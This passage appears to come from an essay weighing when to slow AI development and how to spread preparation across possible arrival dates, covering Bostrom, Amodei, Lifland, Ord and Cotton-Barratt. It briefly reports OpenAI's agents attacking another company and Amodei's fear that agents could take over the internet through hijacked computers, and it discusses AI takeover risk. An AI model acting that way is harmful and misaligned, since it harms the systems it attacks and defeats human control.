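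McAleese and Bostrom disagree mostly about what the aim should be. Suppose the risk from AI is 50 per cent and a year's delay reduces it by 1 percentage point. If the aim is to keep as many living people alive as possible, waiting loses about 0.4 points at the current death rate, because half of the people who die during the year would have survived a launch. At Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, it loses about 1.25 points, which is more than the delay gains, so he would launch. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths don't affect the result, because new generations replace the people who die, and delay is far more attractive.

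In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who defended the paperclip story against Müller and Cannon, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. One critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote its surgery comparison as vague support for going faster, whatever qualifications come with it. Bostrom says that his analysis implies no particular policy. He also leaves future generations for later work, so the delays he calculates are not a recommendation for anyone who cares about those generations. Developing superintelligence also differs from surgery because most of humanity has not agreed to it, whereas a patient can consent to an operation.

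It also matters who decides, because personal survival is different from collective survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If safety research makes launching AGI look just safe enough to such people, they may do it sooner, so better safety methods might not always reduce the overall risk.

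### When a slowdown would help most

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once people have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then test the system itself. The best choice in these models is often to pause at that point for months or a few years before anyone uses the system widely, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

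Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause again. It might move development to secret military projects or less careful countries. If computer chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast when it ended. McAleese shares this last concern, because cheaper chips would let more groups build superintelligence. These problems are reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is. He thinks a leading company would avoid many of them by using some of its lead for extra safety work, although leads now last only a few months.

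Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues that a slowdown is more useful late than early. He thinks the pause many people demanded in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn how to control advanced AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In September 2026 he called the latest models a "gold mine of insight" and wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

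Amodei has a good case that researchers can now do more with extra time. His dismissal of a slowdown in 2023 is less convincing, because governments could also have used the time to hire experts, write laws and begin talks with one another, regardless of what the models could do then. Amodei himself says that society needs time to deliberate, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his complaint that "passing laws can take time".

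In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

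These measures might gain much less time than Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, he estimates that its six-week training delay gains only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but a delay in one stage of development does delay the final result by less if people can keep working on the other stages.

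Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei's proposals are easier to adopt than a pause or a ban and would hurt his company less, but they are far too weak if Lifland is right about how long alignment will take.

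Nobody knows how long a pause would need to last, so it may be better to decide in advance what evidence would justify going ahead than to set a date or a fixed length. In Bostrom's model, researchers do not know whether a new system's risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between, and they test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy in the model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

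## How should effort be spread over possible dates?

A government preparing for dangerous AI has to decide when it needs to be ready. An emergency plan would help if the danger came next year, but a programme to train AI inspectors might do little good for ten years. The government can't spend the same money on both.

### Ord's wide range

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that most people should spread their forecasts for transformative AI over a wide range of dates, and that it is a mistake to argue about whether timelines are short or long. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His central date is 2038, with a 10 per cent chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more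 than 100. He forecasts this event because he wants to know the deadline for making AI safe.

One of Ord's reasons is the lasting disagreement among experts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a central estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who accepts only one of these views has to think the other expert is very unlikely to be right, and Ord sees no good reason to think so when both are equally well informed.

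Ord adds that it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely period. Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast implied a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI during the next American presidential term, more than during any other. Someone who planned only for that term would therefore have a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Disagreement is a good reason for a wide range of dates if you can't tell which experts have the better evidence. It matters less if you have strong evidence that the others lack. Ord also published his figures before METR's investigation of Anthropic led other forecasters to bring their dates forward. But a single year's evidence can mislead. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), Robert Wiblin recalls recording a video about why so many experts had moved their dates later. By the time he published it, opinion was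 already shifting towards earlier dates.

Ord explained both ends of his range in an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, because small improvements to existing methods might be enough. However, much of the recent progress has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and the AI can try again. To learn to run a profitable café this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, and Ord thinks it could need anything from six months to 20 years of experience to do some senior jobs well.

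### Choosing a convenient date, or waiting for a certain one

Ord fears that a minister who hears that experts are unsure will pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts think it might not. In the interview he imagines that some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan immediately, because an eruption within a year would leave no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. But if it makes only the evacuation plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

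The other mistake is to wait until the date is clear. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hurried and clumsy measures.

Forecasters make both mistakes more likely when they give a single year. They may mean an even chance of arrival by then, but Ord thinks most people hear a deadline and feel entitled to complain once it passes. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction although it was meant as an illustration. When a reader asked how to explain a wide forecast to ordinary people, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

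### Comparison with a constant hazard rate

The simplest forecast with the same central date as Ord's has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If there is an even chance of arrival within 12 years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

*1 − 0.5^(t/12)*

This is a continuous rate of about 5.8 per cent a year, or a 5.6 per cent chance of arrival in any one year. The 80 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 40 years.

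| Chance that transformative AI arrives within | Constant hazard rate | Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 10% |
| 5 years | 25% | about 20% |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 99.7% | 90% |

Ord's figures imply a hazard rate that rises and then falls. It averages about 3.5 per cent a year over the first three years, 6.5 per cent between the fifth and twelfth years, and less than 2 per cent after that. This pattern is reasonable for a technology that may need a breakthrough. Companies are increasing their computing power very quickly, so they may find out by the mid-2030s whether existing methods are enough. If they aren't, progress will depend on new ideas.

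For projects that take up to about 12 years, the two forecasts lead to similar plans. A five-year project has a 75 per cent chance of being ready in time under the constant rate and an 80 per cent chance under Ord's forecast, a difference that would change few decisions about the project.

The two forecasts differ much more about what to do if nothing has happened by 2038. With a constant hazard rate, the years already passed don't affect the remaining wait, so people in 2038 would again have an even chance of waiting more than 12 years. On Ord's forecast, they would have an even chance of waiting more than roughly 25 to 40 years, depending on how he spreads the later half of his probability, and should therefore move money from emergency measures to slower work.

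The choice of forecast also matters for institutions that take generations to build. Under the constant rate, the chance that transformative AI takes more than a century is only about 1 in 300, so planners could ignore it. Ord puts the chance at 1 in 10, which is too large to ignore, although he doesn't claim to know what people should do now about the 2120s.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

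Ord recommends hedging against advanced AI arriving early, when people would be least prepared. How much extra effort that case deserves depends on how quickly the benefit of additional work diminishes.

People often assume that returns to effort are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. This is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If solving it might take anywhere from 10 people to 10,000, going from 10 people to 20 is about as likely to lead to a solution as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

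Suppose early arrival has a 20 per cent chance, and effort counts three times as much in that case because people have done less to prepare for it. If *E* is the share of effort aimed at early arrival and *L* the share aimed at late arrival, the total benefit is

*0.2 × 3 × ln E + 0.8 × 1 × ln L*

The total is greatest when people divide their effort in proportion to the two multipliers, 0.6 and 0.8. Early arrival then gets 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 per cent of the effort, more than twice its probability. If the chance of early arrival were 10 per cent, it would get 25 per cent of the effort, and if the chance were 50 per cent, it would get 75 per cent. Changing the forecast therefore changes the division a lot, but both cases always get some effort.

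Without diminishing returns, each unit of effort would be worth 0.6 if people aimed it at early arrival and 0.8 if they aimed it at late arrival, so they should aim all of it at late arrival. The case for a mixed programme therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty.

The example also treats the threefold advantage as permanent. That would be right if work on early arrival were more valuable for a lasting reason, such as greater danger if AI comes early. But if the only reason is that few people have worked on early arrival, the advantage shrinks as more people do. The best division of everyone's effort, past and future, would then be 20 per cent for early arrival and 80 per cent for late.

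Even that could require people today to concentrate on early arrival, because later researchers can do some of the work on late arrival. Suppose today's researchers can do 100 units of work, and later researchers will add 200 if AI comes late. Twenty per cent of the total is 60 units, so today's researchers should spend 60 per cent of their effort on early arrival. If later researchers will add 400 units, today's researchers should spend all their effort on it. This is probably the best argument for concentrating on early arrival, but it assumes that later researchers will add this work whatever people do now.

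### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested how much that assumption matters. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, and asked colleagues to estimate the numbers he needed.

His first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. The colleagues' middle estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that late arrival would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates an extra hour spent on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one spent on late arrival.

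In the second model, work produces more work, as when a researcher trains students who go on to train others. If the total grows exponentially, a 1 per cent increase today is still a 1 per cent increase decades later. About three times as much work had gone into late arrival as into early arrival up to then, so the calculation becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and an hour spent on late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as an hour spent on early arrival.

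Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models, and leaned slightly towards more work on early arrival. His colleagues' estimates of the ratio of later to earlier work ranged from 1.4 to 30, too widely for a firm conclusion. He noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result, and that the answer could change substantially if returns were not logarithmic.

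The numbers are now out of date, since his "early" period ends in 2035, but the distinction between the models is still useful. Writing a test for a dangerous ability fits the first model, while founding a university department fits the second. It is also uncertain how much work people will do on late arrival. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* raises the possibility that people will lose interest in AI safety if progress stalls for decades and the warnings seem discredited. Very late arrival could then be as neglected as very early arrival.

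### The five-year book

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about existential risk, because he thought advanced AI might come too soon for the book to matter. He now meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. After writing it, he decided there was no time for another book, but he now thinks that decision was a mistake.

A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If its arrival would make the book useless, the book's expected value is still 80 per cent of what it would be without that risk. A quick project would have to be at least 80 per cent as good as the book would be without that risk to be the better choice, and Ord thinks people's best option is often several times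 better than their second best.

However, the 80 per cent figure allows only for the chance that the book comes too late. A quick project has a further advantage if effort does more good when AI arrives early. Suppose the quick project does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late and 3 units if it arrives early. With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The book does good only if AI arrives late, so it would have to do 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 units in that case to have the same expected value. With a 50 per cent chance of early arrival, it would have to do 4 units.

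Ord accepts that the neglect of safety work today can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

Slow projects are most likely to justify the wait if they grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. An organisation that grows by 15 per cent a year is about four times as large after ten years. With a constant hazard rate, there is a 56 per cent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Even counting the organisation's size as zero if AI comes first, its expected size after ten years is more than twice its starting size. At 5 per cent growth, the expected size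 would be slightly smaller than at the start.

If returns diminish, this overstates the benefit, because four times as many researchers would make fewer than four times as many discoveries. Ord's examples are also successes, but many books and organisations achieve very little. Wars and other disasters can also ruin slow projects, whatever happens to AI.

### Do specialists neglect slow projects?

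Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who specialise in AI risk focus on it too much. He sees many more appeals for work that will pay off very soon than for work that will take five years or more. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that somebody should count, which nobody seems to have done.

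One reader who replied to Ord's essay agrees with much of it but thinks most specialists should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at about 50 per cent. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous, more neglected and easier to plan for, because less will have changed by then. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks the reverse is often not true.

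His last point is persuasive for work that would be useful at almost any date, such as protecting models from theft or testing them for dangerous abilities, but less so for plans that depend on who is in charge now. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies could lead AI, China could be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment could lead voters to demand regulation. A group that had spent years winning the trust of one company or one administration might have to start again.

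Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Another reader complained that AI companies speed up the race by building advanced systems, which they justify by saying that AI may come soon and that careful people should be in the lead. Ord worries that people may compromise their principles to please whoever currently has power, or make such confident predictions that nobody believes them later.

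Someone else suggested that people should prepare for early arrival now and for late arrival later, if there is still time. This is good advice for work that can wait, such as studying a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, but not for work that takes many years, such as training senior officials or building trust between governments. Delaney accepts that some long-term plans need an early start, but thinks it is generally easier to switch from short-term to long-term work than the reverse.

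A third reader doubts that specialists are well prepared even for the early arrival of advanced AI. He thinks too many of them study alignment and too few try to delay advanced AI, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed when there is less time for it. If he is right, specialists could discuss early dates often and still have a poor plan for them.

### The level of danger and the kind of work

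People's views about the size of the risk also affect which dates they should prepare for. Suppose advanced AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, with a 5 per cent risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 4, so the less likely case accounts for most of the danger. But someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly be fatal, whatever anyone did, may achieve more by preparing for late arrival. Delaney gives versions of both arguments and finds the case for focusing on early arrival slightly stronger. He suggests focusing on the date by which a person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of arrival, which is around 2033 on Ord's forecast.

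MacAskill and Mia Taylor think the best date to prepare for depends on the kind of work. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare what people could achieve if AI research became fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They conclude that experienced researchers who want to stop AI from taking over should mostly prepare for the earliest date, because they can start at once, and that donors should focus on dates closer to 2035. A sudden donation of billions can't produce trained researchers by 2027, but by 2035 it might pay for new organisations or for large numbers of AI workers that people can control.

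Their calculation also includes how good the future would be if people kept control of AI. They estimate that it would be about 30 to 50 per cent better with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a slower transition would make it harder for a few people to seize power. On that basis, reducing the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in other ways to prepare for dates around 2045, when they think humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover. They call their note rough, and say that a different date could easily have come out best for the value of the future if they had made the estimates on another day. The numbers therefore deserve little trust, but the difference between researchers and funders doesn't depend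 on them.

A society can prepare for several dates without each person doing so. In the Wiblin interview, Ord recommends that people specialise in what they are well placed to do. An engineer at an AI company can improve its security this month, while a student might do more good by spending ten years becoming a senior official. Governments and large funders have to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date. Ord gives the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project if it were ten years away.

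Fear of looking foolish can distort these choices in either direction. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it was putting people off preparing for early arrival, because they would probably spend twenty years on work that later looked like a waste of time. Ord now sees it putting people off slow projects, because they imagine how they would feel if AI arrived just before they finished. In both cases the work may be worth doing even if it is likely to look wasted afterwards, just as fire insurance is worth buying though most houses never burn down.
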